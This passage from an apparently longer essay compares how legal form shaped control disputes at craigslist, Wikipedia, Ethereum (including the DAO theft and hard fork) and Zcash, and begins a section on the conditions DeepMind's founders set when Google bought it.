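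Directors who adopt a poison pill must show that they reasonably saw a threat to the company and responded proportionately. Newmark and Buckmaster said the threat was that, after their deaths, eBay might buy shares from their heirs, take control and abandon the site's public-service mission. They relied on an earlier case in which the Delaware courts had let the directors of Time Inc. protect its journalistic culture from a bidder.

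Chandler rejected this defence on the facts. He called free listings "a sales tactic", "not a corporate culture", and found that the two men had adopted the pill mainly to punish eBay for competing. The pill also did little to serve its stated purpose, because they could keep the site as it was for as long as they held a majority, whoever owned eBay's shares. He also rejected the defence in law. Directors of a for-profit corporation must promote its value for its stockholders, he wrote, so a company that had taken millions of dollars from an outside shareholder could not use a poison pill to protect a policy of openly declining to maximise shareholders' wealth.

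The ruling did not oblige craigslist to charge for more listings or to sell advertising. Under the business judgment rule, a court does not question a rational belief that a free service will eventually benefit the business. Buckmaster had testified that he believed this, saying that craigslist would have been an "also-ran" without its community mission. But Chandler found that he and Newmark had not seriously tried to prove that their refusal to charge more increased profits. They might have had a better chance if they had defended the mission as good business, although the finding that they meant to punish eBay would still have counted against them.

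### The criticism of the ruling

Many commentators took the case to mean that Delaware companies must maximise profit even if their owners agree otherwise. Wishnick thought the court was right to strike down the poison pill but objected to that principle. He imagined a company called megslist whose charter says it will maximise shareholder value, except that its employees will work only three days a week, and an investor called zBay that buys in knowing this. On a strict reading of the ruling, a court would refuse to honour the arrangement even though both sides wanted it. He argued that courts should treat profit only as the default purpose, which applies when the parties have not chosen another.

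One answer to Wishnick is that founders with other aims can choose another legal form, so investors can rely on "Inc." to mean a company run for profit. He thought this would help investors little, because those who buy into private companies examine them closely anyway, and a company with unusual aims could add a few letters to its name as a warning. He also argued that the passage on corporate purpose did not bind later courts, because the lack of a real threat and the wish to punish eBay were each enough to decide the case.

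Wishnick's argument would not have saved craigslist, which had never written its values into its charter. He thought Newmark had made a mistake by not getting eBay to agree to them. In 2013 Delaware created the public benefit corporation, a type of company suited to founders like Wishnick's hypothetical founder Meg.

### How the quarrel ended

In June 2015 eBay sold its shares back to craigslist, and both companies dropped their lawsuits. The settlement was confidential, according to an eBay statement in ChannelX's *eBay sells share in craigslist back to craigslist* (2015). The stake was 28.4 percent again because the court had cancelled the dilution, but the price was secret, so there is no way to tell how much the ruling helped eBay in the negotiations. eBay was also about to separate from its payments business, PayPal, according to *EBay sells stake back to Craigslist, ending legal battles*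 (2015), and may have had its own reasons to settle.

Newmark has since found another way to keep his shares from his heirs. In an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, *Craig Newmark on Institutional Maintenance, Giving Away Control* (2026), he said that he had put all his craigslist shares into a nonprofit, which receives the dividends and would receive the proceeds of any sale. He made the decision on the day that Patagonia's founder announced a similar one. Buckmaster still runs craigslist.

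### Advertising and the Spanish Wikipedia

Wikipedia also belonged to a for-profit company when its contributors quarrelled over revenue. It began in 2001 as a side project of Nupedia, a free encyclopedia that the internet entrepreneur Jimmy Wales financed through his company Bomis. Bomis paid Larry Sanger, a philosopher, to run both. A January 2002 press release named both men as founders, with Wales providing the money and Sanger leading the work. Sanger reproduces it in *My role in Wikipedia (links)*, where he collects evidence that he was a co-founder, a title Wales later disputed.

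The founders put one part of their understanding in writing by publishing the articles under the GNU Free Documentation License, which lets anyone copy and republish a text as long as the copies stay under the same licence. They left the question of revenue open. Sanger later recalled that Wales had told him from the beginning that Nupedia would carry advertising once it had enough readers, but the volunteers had no such understanding with either founder.

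By the end of 2001 Bomis had laid off the rest of its staff, and Sanger's job seemed to depend on advertising. His pay had stopped by February 2002, when he wrote to contributors that Bomis "might well start selling ads on Wikipedia sometime within the next few months". He added that the revenue might let him return to his old job.

Edgar Enyedy, a student in Madrid and one of some 20 to 25 regular contributors to the Spanish edition, replied "Good luck with your wikiPAIDia" and left with most of the others. In an interview with the researcher Nathaniel Tkacz, *‘Good luck with your WikiPAIDia’* (2011), he described advertising as the last of several grievances. Wales personally owned the domain names, including the commercial .com address. Bomis controlled the servers, refused the Spanish contributors access to them and ran outdated software on every edition except the English one. Enyedy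 also resented being told to translate English articles, and he saw Sanger as a paid overseer in a project of equals.

The licence gave the contributors the right to fork the encyclopedia, but Bomis had not kept the downloadable copy of the database up to date, so they had to move the articles one at a time. The University of Seville provided a server, and the contributors called the new site Enciclopedia Libre Universal en Español.

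Sanger replied on 27 February that it was "frankly, silly" to think anyone could manage such a large project without paid employees, according to the blog post *on the subject of wikipedia* (2005). He argued that nonprofit projects could have paid staff too. He resigned within days. On 1 March Wales told contributors that there was now "a much less pressing need for funds" and he was calling off all plans for advertising "for now". He also promised to go ahead with plans for a nonprofit foundation to own Wikipedia. The Wikimedia Foundation followed in 2003.

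### What the two founders said afterwards

The founders argued over these events in January 2011, after Wired UK published a shortened version of Enyedy's interview. Wales told the magazine that Sanger had been "absolutely adamant" that Wikipedia must have advertising, and that his own refusal had made Wikipedia what it became. He said the fork "did not provoke any changes of any kind".

Sanger called this a lie. He said Wales had long favoured advertising, while he himself was still uneasy about it in December 2001, when his salary was at stake. As evidence, he reprinted Wales's message of 1 March 2002 in *Jimmy Wales on advertisement* (2011). But he accepted that the fork "might well have been the straw that finally tipped the scales" towards a Wikipedia without advertising, according to *In the news* (2011), a report in Wikipedia's community newspaper, The Signpost.

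The message of 1 March fits Sanger's account better than Wales's, because Wales would have had no plans to call off if he had always refused advertising. Wales also wrote in it that grants usually come with conditions, while advertising money is "virtually 100% string-free". But Sanger's February announcement had presented advertising as a way to pay for his job, so by then he was at least willing to accept it. Neither founder seems to have objected to advertising as firmly as the Spanish contributors did.

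### How much the fork mattered

Enyedy claimed that Wales feared other language editions would fork too, and that the foundation, the .org address, the better software and the absence of advertising all came from the Spanish contributors' demands. He recalled that Wales wrote to him afterwards to say that there would be a foundation with a place in it for him.

The dates are consistent with this. Wales dropped the advertising plans about two weeks after the Spanish contributors left, and he would have known that any other edition could do the same. But he attributed the decision to Sanger's resignation, which removed the salary that advertising was supposed to cover. The foundation was also under discussion before the fork, when Enyedy himself asked for one and Wales replied that it was hard to set up.

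The fork probably did more to keep advertising out later than to stop Wales's first plan. Money alone can explain why he gave up that plan in March 2002, but not why "for now" became permanent, because Wikipedia's costs kept growing and advertising would have covered them easily. Anyone who proposed advertising again knew that one group of volunteers had already left over a single sentence about it. Sanger's concession supports this reading. He had no wish to flatter Enyedy, who had compared him to Big Brother, although the concession did help his case against Wales. Nobody can say what would have happened if the Spanish contributors had stayed.

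The fork failed as a competitor. The Spanish Wikipedia stalled for at least a year, but within two years it was larger than its rival, and by 2011 it had almost 700,000 articles to the fork's roughly 45,000. Enyedy said that he and the others had never meant the new site to last and had set it up as "a form of pressure". But the fork also meant that the people who objected most strongly to Bomis were no longer on Wikipedia while Wales was planning the foundation.

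### What the difference in legal form explains

Wikipedia's Spanish contributors had more influence over the site than craigslist's users had over craigslist because the contributors had the right to take the encyclopedia with them if they left. Company law does not explain the difference, since both websites belonged to for-profit companies in early 2002. Craigslist's users could complain about eBay, as many did in 2004, but leaving was harder for them because the listings were useful only where everybody else was looking.

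The difference in legal form mattered later. The Wikimedia Foundation has no shares, so no former colleague can sell a quarter of it to a competitor, and its directors answer to no investors if they turn down revenue. At craigslist, a gift of shares that both men thought worthless gave Knowlton, and then eBay, a permanent interest in higher profits, which a court was willing to protect.

Neither site's legal form determined what it would charge. A nonprofit may sell advertising, and in 2002 Wales cited the National Geographic Society, which got much of its income from ads. Although craigslist was a for-profit company, it remained nearly free because two people who wanted it that way held 71.6 percent of the votes.

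## Ethereum: the 2014 choice between a company and a foundation

Ethereum is a shared ledger that runs programs. Thousands of computers each keep a copy and carry out the same instructions, so no single operator can quietly change a record or stop a program. Bitcoin had already shown that strangers could keep a common record of payments this way. In late 2013 Vitalik Buterin, a 19-year-old programmer who had co-founded *Bitcoin Magazine*, proposed a ledger that could also hold programs. Users would pay in a currency called ether to run them.

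Eight people came to be recognised as co-founders: Buterin, Mihai Alisie, Anthony Di Iorio, Charles Hoskinson, Amir Chetrit, Joseph Lubin, Gavin Wood and Jeffrey Wilcke. The first public announcement, in January 2014, listed a core team of only four, according to what is now the Ethereum Foundation's blog. Wood and Wilcke wrote software, while Hoskinson, Chetrit, Lubin and Di Iorio worked mainly on the business side.

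### A company or a foundation

According to Alisie (2015), in *Mihai’s Ethereum Project Update. The First Year*, the founders agreed early to fund the work by selling ether to the public before the network opened. They had not agreed what kind of organisation would sell it.

Hoskinson, then chief executive, wanted a company. Taylor Gerring, an early contributor who disagreed with him, summed up Hoskinson's position as "let's set this up like Google, and make it a corporation", according to *Charles Hoskinson*, a page on the project-history website Early Days of Ethereum. Investors in a company could have paid for salaries and lawyers when nobody on the team was being paid, and shares would have settled who could outvote whom.

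The founders already had a for-profit company, EthSuisse, which Alisie and a partner, Herbert Sterchi, had incorporated in the Swiss town of Zug in February 2014. As late as May, the team hoped to combine a company with a foundation. It argued on the Ethereum Foundation's blog that Ethereum would be "a hollow shell" without applications, so nonprofit, public-good parts had to grow alongside commercial products.

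Opponents of a company argued that its owners would eventually want a return from the network itself, and that everyone who had built on it would then depend on them. Alisie wrote that the founders had all seen what "not being evil" meant to some people once profit was involved, alluding critically to Google's old motto.

The sale of ether made it possible to fund a nonprofit. In *Meet Vitalik Buterin, the 20-Year-Old Who Is Decentralizing Everything*, Buterin explained to Schneider how a team designs a protocol with its own currency and sells the first units to fund development. Buyers would get ether they could spend on the network or resell, but no shares or votes. The founders could therefore raise millions without giving investors the right to take over decisions if the project ran short of money.

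### The meeting in Zug

On 5 June 2014, Lubin wrote on the project's blog that development had "gone very well" (Lubin 2014, *Ethereum Project Update*). Two days later the founders met in Zug, and the leadership broke up.

According to Early Days of Ethereum's *Red Wedding*, the other seven founders came to the meeting for a formality: they had to appear in person to become officers of EthSuisse. Instead, they spent the day airing their complaints about one another, and at the end the group of eight dissolved. Participants called the meeting the Red Wedding, after a massacre in *Game of Thrones*. Buterin asked Alisie, Wilcke, Wood, Lubin and Di Iorio to return but left out Hoskinson and Chetrit. Gerring and Stephan Tual, who handled communications, took their places. Hoskinson and Chetrit kept the title of co-founder and their allocations of ether.

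Buterin seems to have had no formal power to do this. He was not yet an officer of the company and had made the trip to become one. But he had written the proposal that brought everyone together, and the programmers were willing to follow him. The code was open source, so anyone who kept the company without the programmers would have had little to sell.

The participants disagree about the reason. Hoskinson has said that he wanted venture capital and a formal governance structure while Buterin wanted a nonprofit. By that account, he was removed over a good-faith disagreement about legal form. Gerring remembers a loss of trust, and thought that Hoskinson's claims were "more bravado than substance". Laura Shin's book *The Cryptopians* supports Gerring, describing at length colleagues' doubts about the stories Hoskinson told of his own past. Hoskinson dismissed the book as fiction. Camila Russo's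 *The Infinite Machine* puts more weight on the divide between the businessmen and the programmers. Alisie's history of the first year mentions "intense soul-searching sessions" but not the meeting or the two men who lost their posts. Buterin said in 2022 that his biggest non-technical regret was picking eight co-founders so quickly and with so little care.

Gerring gained a post from the outcome, so his account alone is not enough evidence. But a disagreement over legal form does not explain who stayed. Lubin stayed, although he was as much a businessman as Hoskinson and soon started his own company, and so did Alisie, who had set up EthSuisse. Chetrit, according to Early Days of Ethereum, was open about being there for the money and spent much of his time on another project. The founders probably removed Hoskinson and Chetrit because they no longer trusted or needed them, and this left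 the supporters of a company too weak to win the argument that followed.

### The foundation and the sale of ether

On 14 July 2014 Buterin, Gerring and Alisie incorporated Stiftung Ethereum, a Swiss foundation usually called the Ethereum Foundation. That day, the Ethereum Foundation (2014) explained that the founders' many disagreements had come down to the question of profit. They had concluded that only a nonprofit with a declared mission could keep the protocol and the software "as pure as possible". The mission was to develop, maintain, nurture and explore the new technology in service of a "free, open and decentralized world".

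The public sale opened later that month and ran for 42 days. Buyers received 2,000 ether per bitcoin at first and 1,337 by the end. The Foundation took in more than 31,500 bitcoins, worth about $18 million, for some 60 million ether. Another 12 million went to early contributors and the Foundation. The founders could therefore still become very rich from a nonprofit project, but owning ether gave them no legal control over the Foundation.

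The Foundation had no shareholders who could vote out a bad board, and it struggled to recruit suitable members. Wood reported on the Ethereum Foundation's blog that in early 2015 the founders agreed to give up their posts to accomplished professionals with few conflicts of interest. Three such outsiders joined the board that August and resigned together in December. According to the company register entries in Early Days of Ethereum's *Stiftung Ethereum*, Buterin was then the only board member for seven months, and the Foundation may have been breaking Swiss law because it had no board member living in Switzerland.

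Several founders left to build the commercial ventures that the Foundation had ruled out for itself. Hoskinson and his former assistant, Jeremy Wood, started the company IOHK in 2015 and developed Cardano, a rival ledger. Lubin founded ConsenSys, a software firm in Brooklyn that builds products on Ethereum. Gavin Wood co-founded Ethcore, later renamed Parity Technologies, and then created Polkadot, a network that connects separate ledgers.

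### The theft from The DAO

In April 2016 Tual and two colleagues, the brothers Christoph and Simon Jentzsch, launched The DAO, an investment fund run as a program on Ethereum. More than 18,000 people put in about 11.5 million ether, roughly a seventh of the ether then in existence. They were to vote on which projects to finance, and the program would pay out the money without any managers.

An investor who wanted to leave could ask the program for their share. The program sent the ether before reducing the investor's balance, and in June an attacker exploited that order. After each payment, the attacker's own program asked for another before the previous request had finished. The DAO's program checked the balance, which had not changed yet, and paid again. Someone with a claim to 100 ether could collect 3,000 by repeating this 30 times. The attacker took about 3.6 million ether, then worth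 about $50 million. The ether went into an offshoot of The DAO whose rules froze it for about four weeks, which gave everyone else time to argue about what to do.

The proposed remedy was a hard fork, a change of rules that older software rejects. Computers running the new software would record The DAO's ether as moved to a refund program, from which investors could reclaim their money. Computers running the old software would still record the ether as the attacker's.

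Supporters of the fork, including Buterin, argued that a programming mistake did not entitle the attacker to the ether, just as an unlocked door does not entitle a burglar to what is inside. They also worried that the thief would start with more than 4 percent of all ether when Ethereum adopted its planned system, in which holders would maintain the ledger in proportion to their holdings. The stolen ether was still frozen, so taking it back would not hurt any innocent buyer. In their view, a change that most users accepted was legitimate, because a public ledger has always depended on what its users agree to run.

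Opponents replied that The DAO's own terms gave the code priority over any description of it, so the attacker had done only what the code allowed. The Foundation had advertised programs that run exactly as written, free of third-party interference. If people could undo one outcome because enough of them disliked it, courts and governments could ask them to undo others. Critics also suspected favouritism, since The DAO's creators and most prominent supporters came from Ethereum's inner circle, while most small investors who lose money to faulty code get no refund.

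Hoskinson called the proposal "an extremely bad idea" in an essay on the website of IOG, the later name of his company. He thought the underlying problem was governance, because several founders now ran companies with duties to their own investors, and the Foundation, the one body that should have been neutral, was taking sides. In 2014 he had wanted the more conventional organisation instead of the nonprofit.

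### The vote and the split

In mid-July a website polled holders of ether, who voted for or against the fork by sending an empty transaction to one of two addresses. Each account's vote was weighted by the ether it held. The vote was 87 percent in favour, but the accounts that voted held only 5.5 percent of all ether, so supporters held less than 5 percent. About a quarter of the votes in favour came from a single address. The poll is weak evidence of what most holders wanted, because the notice was short and many may not have known about the vote or may have been content with either result.

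The vote was also not binding. Wilcke's team used it to choose the default setting in its widely used Ethereum software, but users could choose the other setting. The miners, who maintained the ledger at the time, mostly accepted the fork, which took effect on 20 July 2016. The register then still showed Buterin as the Foundation's only board member, and a second joined six days later. His support surely influenced the miners, but neither he nor the Foundation could compel them to accept the fork.

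A minority kept running the old rules, and their ledger became Ethereum Classic. The two ledgers share every record up to the fork, so anyone who held ether that day then had both currencies. Hoskinson's company later paid developers to work on Classic. The main network kept the name Ethereum, the Foundation's money and most of the applications. Classic was still running on about 500 computers in November 2026.

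The 2014 mission could not settle the argument because both camps wanted a free, open and decentralised world. They discovered only under pressure that they disagreed about whether such a world allows people to correct a program's result. Since the software was open, the losing side could act on its own interpretation of the mission without persuading a board or a court.

### Who directs the Foundation

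By early 2025 the Foundation had three registered board members: Buterin, the Swiss lawyer Patrick Storchenegger and Aya Miyaguchi, who had been executive director since 2018. Ether had lagged behind other cryptocurrencies in a rising market, and infighting had driven out a veteran developer, as McGrath (2025) reported in *Ethereum, beset by infighting, sags behind other tokens in a bull market*. Critics complained that the Foundation sold its ether at price peaks. Lubin publicly called for new leadership but praised Miyaguchi's record, according to Crypto News Australia's *Ethereum Foundation Announces Leadership Shake-Up*.

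Buterin had announced leadership changes on 18 January, but he resented the campaign to force Miyaguchi out and called some of the attacks on her "pure evil", according to The Block's *'You are making my job harder'* (2025). On 21 January he wrote on X, "The person deciding the new EF leadership team is me", and said this would be so until the Foundation had a "proper board", as quoted in CryptoPotato's *Ethereum Foundation Dissent Dampens ETH Price as Vitalik Asserts Authority*.

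On paper, Buterin was one of three board members, and another was the director whose job was in question. Unless the Foundation's statutes gave him a special vote, he needed at least one of the other two to agree. His authority in 2025 seems to have depended, as it had in Zug, on other people's willingness to accept his decision.

In March 2025 the Foundation named Hsiao-Wei Wang and Tomasz Stańczak co-executive directors (Ethereum Foundation, *Welcoming a new EF leadership structure*, 2025). Miyaguchi became president, and in April the Foundation set out separate roles for the board and the managers (Ethereum Foundation, 2025). Buterin still had influence after the change. In February 2026 Stańczak wrote on the Foundation's blog that Buterin had "set a tone" for the organisation that year with a series of tweets. Stańczak soon stepped down, and Bastian Aue became co-executive director alongside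 Wang.

### The 2026 Mandate

On 13 March 2026 the board published the Ethereum Foundation Mandate, a 38-page statement of purpose that describes the Foundation as "not the parent, owner, or ruler of Ethereum". The Foundation's first aim is to protect the network's censorship resistance, open source code, privacy and security. Ethereum would pass the Mandate's "walkaway test" if it could keep working and developing without the Foundation and today's core developers. The board therefore wants the Foundation's influence to shrink over time, and counts this as success.

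The board also returned to the question The DAO had raised. It wrote that the Foundation "cannot force hard forks or protocol changes", which matches what happened in 2016, when a minority refused to follow the hard fork. It also wrote that no social layer should override the protocol's guarantees "lightly", but this would not have settled the dispute, because Buterin and his allies did not think they were acting lightly.

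The Foundation signed the text and recorded it on the Ethereum ledger, so nobody can quietly alter it, but that does not make it enforceable. A Swiss federal authority supervises the Foundation, according to Zug Blockchain, an anonymous industry site, but boards keep wide discretion. People who bought ether in 2014 might complain to the authority as donors, but they received ether for their money.

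On 20 March Aue told the Foundation's staff to commit personally to the Mandate by the following Monday or be treated as having resigned, according to a lawsuit described by Torpey (2026) in *Ethereum Foundation Allegedly Fired Cancer Patient Who Objected to Suicide Pledge*. Many objected to a mock software licence in the document, under which users vow to kill themselves with a sword if they fail to keep their code open. Aue replied that it was a deliberate cultural reference and not meant literally. Fifty-three employees signed a letter in which they supported the Mandate's general direction but refused to affirm it "under these conditions". Aue treated the letter as a commitment and let them all keep their jobs.

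On 6 April he dismissed the letter's two organisers, Kayleen Fulton and Trent Van Epps. Fulton sued the Foundation, Aue and Buterin in November, alleging that the dismissal was retaliation for the letter and discrimination over a cancer diagnosis she had disclosed 13 days earlier. In May, lawyers for the Foundation's Singapore affiliate had denied any wrongdoing. No court has yet ruled on her claims.

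At least eight senior researchers and leaders left in the first five months of 2026, according to The Defiant's *Ethereum Foundation is Under Pressure After Departures*. All three leads of the protocol team left that year. Commentators blamed the Mandate, but none of those leaving gave it as the reason, according to Protos' *Bizarre Ethereum Foundation anime letter blamed for mass resignations*. In June the Foundation cut a fifth of its staff (Mullick, 2026, *Ethereum Foundation cuts 20% of staff amid leadership shakeup*). Buterin defended a leaner organisation that would depend less on selling ether.

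Dankrad Feist, a former Foundation researcher, proposed a separate institution with at least $1 billion and a leader whose job would be to fight for Ethereum's competitive position. The company Hoskinson favoured would have had such a leader from the start, and investors who insisted on one.

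## Zcash: the nonprofit board and the staff who left in 2026

Zcash is a cryptocurrency much like Bitcoin, whose ledger shows every payment, but Zcash users can hide a payment's sender, recipient and amount. They do this by attaching a zero-knowledge proof, which lets other computers check that the payment is valid without seeing those details. In January 2026 almost everyone at the Electric Coin Company (ECC), which had launched Zcash, resigned after a dispute with Bootstrap, the nonprofit that owned it, over selling ECC's wallet software to a new business that outside investors would finance.

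Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, began the research in 2013 with his students Ian Miers and Christina Garman. They began working with Alessandro Chiesa, Madars Virza, Eli Ben-Sasson and Eran Tromer, who had developed a more efficient kind of proof. Zooko Wilcox, a computer security specialist, led the company that turned the research into a working currency in October 2016.

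### Why the owners gave the company away

ECC began as a for-profit company because it needed investors, and a nonprofit can't sell shares. The investors also received part of the founders' reward, a portion of the new coins created in the first four years.

As that reward neared its end, the Zcash community voted in January 2020 to set aside 20 percent of mining rewards, the new coins the network pays miners. According to Zcash's documentation, ECC would receive 7 percent, a separate nonprofit called the Zcash Foundation 5 percent, and outside developers 8 percent in grants. ECC could not use its share to reward founders, investors or owners for past work, so its shareholders could not take out the company's main income.

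A majority of Electric Coin Company's owners voted that year to donate the whole company to Bootstrap, a new public charity. The company's *ECC’s owners to donate ECC* argued that it would benefit from working like a startup while being governed by a public-serving organisation. The charity's tax exemption would also protect the development money.

In *ECC's owners to donate ECC to the community*, a discussion on the Zcash forum, a participant who knew what the shareholders had discussed broadly supported the donation but pointed out two drawbacks. The development fund would expire in 2024, and a nonprofit would find it harder to replace that money with commercial revenue. Bootstrap would also have a board that chose its own successors, instead of shareholders who understood the business and could change its directors. The 2025 dispute involved both problems.

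### The offer for the wallet

In 2024 ECC released Zashi, a phone wallet for private payments. The wallet later earned fees when users exchanged currencies. In October 2025 the price of Zcash's coin, ZEC, more than doubled in less than a week, and an outside promoter offered to bring in investors.

Josh Swihart, ECC's chief executive, negotiated with the promoter. The board had appointed him in late 2023 to succeed Wilcox, who wrote that the two had often disagreed about how to do things but "never disagreed by why", according to The Block's *Zcash founder Zooko Wilcox steps down from Electric Coin CEO role*. Four of the directors who appointed Swihart later opposed him: Garman, the entrepreneur Alan Fairless, the protocol engineer Zaki Manian, and the investor Michelle Lai (known as ml_sudo). Paul Brigner, an ECC executive who also sat on Bootstrap's board, supported Swihart.

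Under the proposal, a new for-profit company would take over Zashi and hire the people who had built it. Swihart would run the new company, and Brigner would run what was left of Bootstrap. The buyers offered $1.5 million, payable over nine years, according to Bootstrap's *Understanding the Situation*. In the last quarter of 2025 the wallet was earning fees at an annual rate of $4 million to $5 million, so the price was about four months of fees. At 5 percent interest, nine yearly payments would be worth about $1.2 million today.

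That comparison makes the directors' case look somewhat stronger than it was, because it uses revenue rather than profit and the wallet had earned at this rate only during a boom. But even a much lower estimate of its normal income would have made $1.5 million look low.

### What the law required of the board

Nonprofit law allowed the sale to a private company as long as the charity received a fair price, and the directors said they saw great advantages in outside capital. But Swihart was running the seller while preparing to run the buyer, so the directors had to show that insiders had not set the price. Under a "safe harbour" in US tax rules, the tax authority presumes that the price is fair if directors with no stake in the deal approve it, rely on evidence of what comparable assets sell for, and record their reasons at the time.

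Bootstrap's *Deal Timeline* (2026), the directors' account of the negotiations, explains why they thought the proposal failed this test. They received no formal documents until 3 December. The draft resolution cited three independent valuations, but they found none usable. The first came from a firm whose hiring Swihart had managed. It estimated the cost of rebuilding the software instead of what a buyer would pay, and it left out some of the assets. The directors never saw the second, an internal audit. The third was the buyer's own offer.

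The promoter wanted signatures by 1 January and suggested agreeing on the price later. The directors understood from their lawyers that this would forfeit the safe harbour. They asked the accounting firm Deloitte for a new valuation, but it declined because there was too little time.

In Bootstrap's public statement, *We Are All Zashi*, the directors wrote that "good intentions do not satisfy legal requirements", that they had no discretion in the matter, and that any donor could sue. The last two claims go too far. The law let the board decide whether to sell, to whom and on what terms, as long as the price and the process were fair. Donors rarely have standing to sue, though a state attorney general could have challenged the sale.

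The staff thought the price should reflect what Bootstrap would have if they left, since the software was open source and they could fork it. The directors summed up the staff's message as $1.5 million now, or nothing once everyone had gone. The staff's argument has some merit, because a wallet without developers loses value quickly. But if a charity's managers could lower the price of its assets by threatening to leave, they could always buy them cheaply, which the rules on insider deals exist to prevent.

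Each side accused the other of private inurement, the enrichment of insiders from a charity. One employee wrote that the directors had been absent through the lean years and might now be trying to "extract value from work the board did not create". The directors replied that they had helped raise money for much of 2024 and 2025, and that the employees were the ones who stood to gain from the sale. The employees' letters are quoted from Bootstrap's *Responding to Concerns*, where the directors chose the extracts and answered them, so the staff's case may have been stronger than it appears there.

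In the sharpest exchange, Manian reportedly told Kris Nuttycombe, one of the developers, that the board had to go through an extensive process to transfer an asset, and that if the asset became worthless, "we have fulfilled our obligations". The directors said he was describing the legal test and did not want the wallet to fail. The remark is roughly right as law, because a board that follows a fair process is unlikely to be liable for a bad result. But it gave the developers, who had spent years on the wallet, little reason to stay.

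### How the staff came to leave

According to the directors, Brigner told them on 13 December to accept the deal or Swihart would fork the project and take all the employees. Later that month the staff sent a notice of "protected concerted activity", a term from US labour law for employees acting together over their working conditions. The directors did not think the law covered a demand to transfer assets to a company that the employees would partly own.

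The directors also tried to speak to the staff directly, but had email addresses for only a few of them. They called a meeting for 30 December, but Swihart invited all the employees and the promoter to a board meeting at the same time. The directors later admitted that they could have moved their own meeting.

On 2 January 2026 the directors put Swihart on paid leave and removed Brigner from the board. Manian reluctantly agreed to act as chief executive. The board told the finance director to sell about 8,000 ZEC, worth roughly $4 million, because the company had only enough dollars to last seven and a half months. Several employees called the order retaliation and insider trading. The directors replied that ZEC was a commodity, so the rules on insider trading in shares didn't apply, and that the sale was about 0.5 percent of a day's trading.

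Swihart left on 4 January, and most of the remaining staff followed two days later. According to The Block's *Zcash developers quit, form new company after board clash* (2026), he called it a constructive discharge, meaning that an employer has made conditions so bad that resigning counts as being dismissed. In their resignation letters, staff complained of "objectively intolerable working conditions". Bootstrap replied that nobody's pay or duties had changed except those of the chief executive, who was still being paid. For a while Brigner was ECC's only employee.

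Swihart and Brigner also argued that the four directors' three-year terms had expired, which would have let Brigner appoint a new board. Bootstrap relied on a Delaware rule that directors stay in office until someone replaces them. A participant in the forum discussion *A message from the Bootstrap board* thought the directors had misread the law, because Bootstrap's governing documents required directors to resign if their terms expired and nobody re-elected them. No court decided the point. Before 2020 the shareholders could have settled the whole dispute by electing a board, but after that nobody outside the board had a vote.

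Some holders of the currency blamed the staff. "You may have created Zcash, but you do not own it," one wrote in the same discussion, complaining that publicly announcing everyone had quit had cost investors millions. The price did fall sharply, but the network kept running. By mid-November one ZEC was worth about $970, nearly twice its price at the time of the walkout.

### What Bootstrap kept and what it lost

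The two sides had settled by mid-March. Bootstrap sold the Zashi technology to the former staff's new company, the Zcash Open Development Lab (ZODL), which had already renamed the wallet Zodl. ECC would close. Fairless, Garman and colleagues announced in *A message from the Bootstrap board* that the four directors were keeping their seats.

Neither side's announcement included a price, so outsiders can't tell whether the board's resistance earned the charity more than $1.5 million. In January the directors warned that a for-profit wallet might start open and later exploit its users, and said that a sale should either preserve equivalent safeguards or raise money for other open Zcash projects. Bootstrap got money, but the announcement listed no safeguards for the wallet's users.

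On 9 March ZODL announced that it had raised more than $25 million from investors including Paradigm, a16z crypto and Coinbase Ventures, according to The Defiant's *Zcash Dev Team's New Company Raises $25M in Seed Round*. Cypherpunk Technologies, a listed company that holds a large stock of ZEC, contributed about a fifth, according to its *Cypherpunk Makes $5M Investment into Zcash Open Development Lab (ZODL)* (2026). Swihart had become an adviser to Cypherpunk in December, while he was still negotiating with Bootstrap. The size of the round suggests that $1.5 million was too little for the wallet, though the investors were also paying for the team.

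When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in 2023, the staff got him reinstated by threatening to leave. Bootstrap's directors did not give in. They kept control of the charity but lost all the people who had made its main asset valuable, and then sold the asset to them. Bootstrap still describes itself as a funded nonprofit. It plans to work on the concentration of Zcash mining, where one group of miners has produced 46 percent of blocks on average. A group with more than half could reverse recent payments. Bootstrap has money for this work, but the developers who know Zcash best now work elsewhere.

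### Who controls the name and the code

Neither side could take the name Zcash with it. The Electric Coin Company (ECC) had given the trademark to the Zcash Foundation in 2019 on condition that both organisations agree on its use. If either withdrew, the other would get all the rights, according to ECC's *Electric Coin Co. donates Zcash trademark to Zcash Foundation*. Swihart withdrew ECC from the agreement in August 2024. ECC argued that two organisations with a veto held too much power over Zcash and might attract regulators, and it asked the Foundation not to use the trademark to govern the protocol.

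In late 2025 the Foundation sought to enforce its rights by demanding a web domain from a group called Zcash Strategy, according to Coinspeaker. The settlement also gave it the z.cash website and the official X account, which ECC had run until then. Around June 2026 it took over the main code repositories, Coinlive reported, though the open licences still let anyone copy the code. The Foundation was independent of both Bootstrap and ECC and already owned the trademark, so the dispute never put the name at risk.

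### How development is paid for

ECC's 7 percent share of mining rewards ended in 2024, and ZODL relies mainly on its investors. According to the Japanese exchange bitbank, the Foundation had about $36.7 million in liquid assets at the end of March 2026, enough for 11 years at its current spending. A committee called Zcash Community Grants still receives 8 percent of mining rewards, and another share pays for grants that holders of the currency vote on.

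Brigner, now ZODL's head of policy, is moving his lobbying work into a separate nonprofit, which has asked the committee for $750,000 for its first year (zcashesp, 2026, *Presentamos Pretty Good Policy para Zcash*). But the committee may lose its income. In October Sean Bowe, a Zcash cryptographer, proposed putting its 8 percent share into a reserve that would pay for future mining rewards. Swihart called this a half measure and wanted to end the coin holders' share too (Chae Dong-su, 2026). ZODL has $25 million from investors, so it can afford these cuts more easily than developers who live on grants.

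Wilcox has since co-written a draft that would divert the 8 percent to a legal defence fund and move 50,000 ZEC, worth about $49 million, into the reserve. The draft was still a proposal on 12 November, according to Basis Desk's *Zcash Draft ZIP Diverts Grants to Legal Defense Fund* (2026).

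## DeepMind: the conditions its founders set when Google bought it

DeepMind is an artificial intelligence laboratory in London that Google bought in January 2014. Its founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, sold it on the conditions that Google would not put their technology to military use and that an ethics and safety board would oversee the most powerful systems they built. Twelve years later Google agreed to let the Pentagon run its AI models, which the laboratory develops, on classified networks. The terms of the sale have not been published, so outsiders can't tell whether Google broke a contract or an informal promise.

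### What the founders set out to build

Hassabis, a chess prodigy who had designed video games and taken a doctorate in neuroscience, officially founded DeepMind on 15 November 2010. Its mission was to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else, according to Hal Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article in the magazine *1843*. Hassabis wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that can do intellectual tasks at least as well as people.

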